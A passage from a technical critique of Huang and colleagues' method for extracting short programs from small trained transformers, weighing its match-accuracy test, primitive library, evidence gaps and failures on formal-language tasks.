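No library primitive fitted either the attention matrix or the MLP. The library has an operation that keeps only the largest entry, but it cannot recognise a spread-out input and end the list, which is probably why it failed. Huang and colleagues instead inspected the matrix visually and examined the MLP's outputs on sample inputs. Their description is convincing, but it is weaker evidence than a primitive would be, because they run a primitive in place of the MLP.

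Most parts of the programs need this kind of reading. Across all the programs, primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of MLPs.

### A library of familiar rules

The library is also biased toward rules that people already know. It contains "previous position" and "same token", the two rules behind the copying program that theorists had proposed. The search tries attention primitives in a fixed order and accepts the first that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy, even if the learned matrix does something slightly different.

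Huang and colleagues also show the copying program's matrices after rounding alone, without replacing them with primitives from the library. The same diagonal patterns appear with more noise, so the copying mechanism did not come from the library, though the library made it look tidier. The pruned program copied 93% of lists correctly before the replacement and all of them afterwards.

Replacement can also push the final program below the required 90%, because the limits on replacement are relative to the pruned program's score. A program for counting from one number to another dropped from 94% to 86%, and one for finding the majority in three interleaved strings dropped from 92% to 80%. For both tasks, another model gave a final program that stayed above 90%.

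### What a 90% match proves

Match accuracy is a form of the output test, so a program can pass without working like the model. The sorting model sorts 98% to 100% of lists correctly, depending on their length. Any correct sorting program, including one that computes final positions, would therefore match the model on at least 98% of lists. The extracted program matches it on only 90%, so choosing between the two programs by match accuracy would favor the one that works differently from the model.

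The evidence for the extracted program is stronger because the program comes from the model's own weights, and because the ablations during pruning showed that the remaining lines are almost sufficient. That evidence also has gaps, since fitted gates can leave out pathways that the model normally uses, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with their circuit of six pieces. An interchange test could provide further evidence, since each variable in the program belongs to a known head or MLP. In the copying task, for example, an experimenter could swap in the "previous token" from another list and check whether the model outputs the number that the program predicts.

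The 10% of inputs on which a program may differ from the model are also worth examining. If the differences are scattered, the program may only lack small corrections. If they are concentrated in the longest inputs or in those the model gets wrong, the program is missing something specific. Separate figures for the network's right and wrong answers, like Towell and Shavlik's, would be just as informative here.

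The final copying program reportedly matches the model on 94% of lists, which is lower than their accuracies imply. The model copies over 99% of lists correctly at every length, and the program copies 100%, to the nearest percent, so the two should agree on at least 98%. The discrepancy suggests that accuracy and match were measured with different inputs or settings.

### When extraction fails

Huang and colleagues do not expect their method to work on every model. If a model relies on a collection of shortcuts that fail on longer inputs, there may be no short program to find. They regard failures on such models as a "scientific insight" about transformers rather than a fault in the method.

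Some of the evidence from Huang and colleagues supports this. They took six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest ones, and repeated the first stage of pruning using only the short inputs. Three passed the 90% test. For the other three, the match stayed near zero once the normalisation divisor was constant, even though these models gave the right answers. When the researchers restored normal layer normalisation in the models that had failed, most still needed a large share of their connections, so the constant divisor was not the only obstacle.

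But generalisation does not always coincide with successful extraction. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs. On the interleaved majority task, none generalised, yet two yielded programs. The programs were fairly consistent across seeds. The ten models trained on the most frequent letter task had seven different sets of remaining connections, and all seven led to the same program.

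All the models are small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task. They also use an older way of encoding positions than most current language models do. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data is so varied, but they suggest it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

For five formal languages, models generalised but extraction failed. These are the cases in which it is hardest to accept that a failed model has no short program. All five models depended on normal layer normalisation. For one of the languages, theory predicts that no program exists in a related dialect of RASP. For nested brackets, however, extraction worked at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, even though changing the 4 to a 3 in the rule for depth 4 gives a short program for depth 3. The depth-3 model may have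 learned a more complicated method, or it may use the short one in a form that depends on normalisation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method can miss a short program when the model uses it in such a form.
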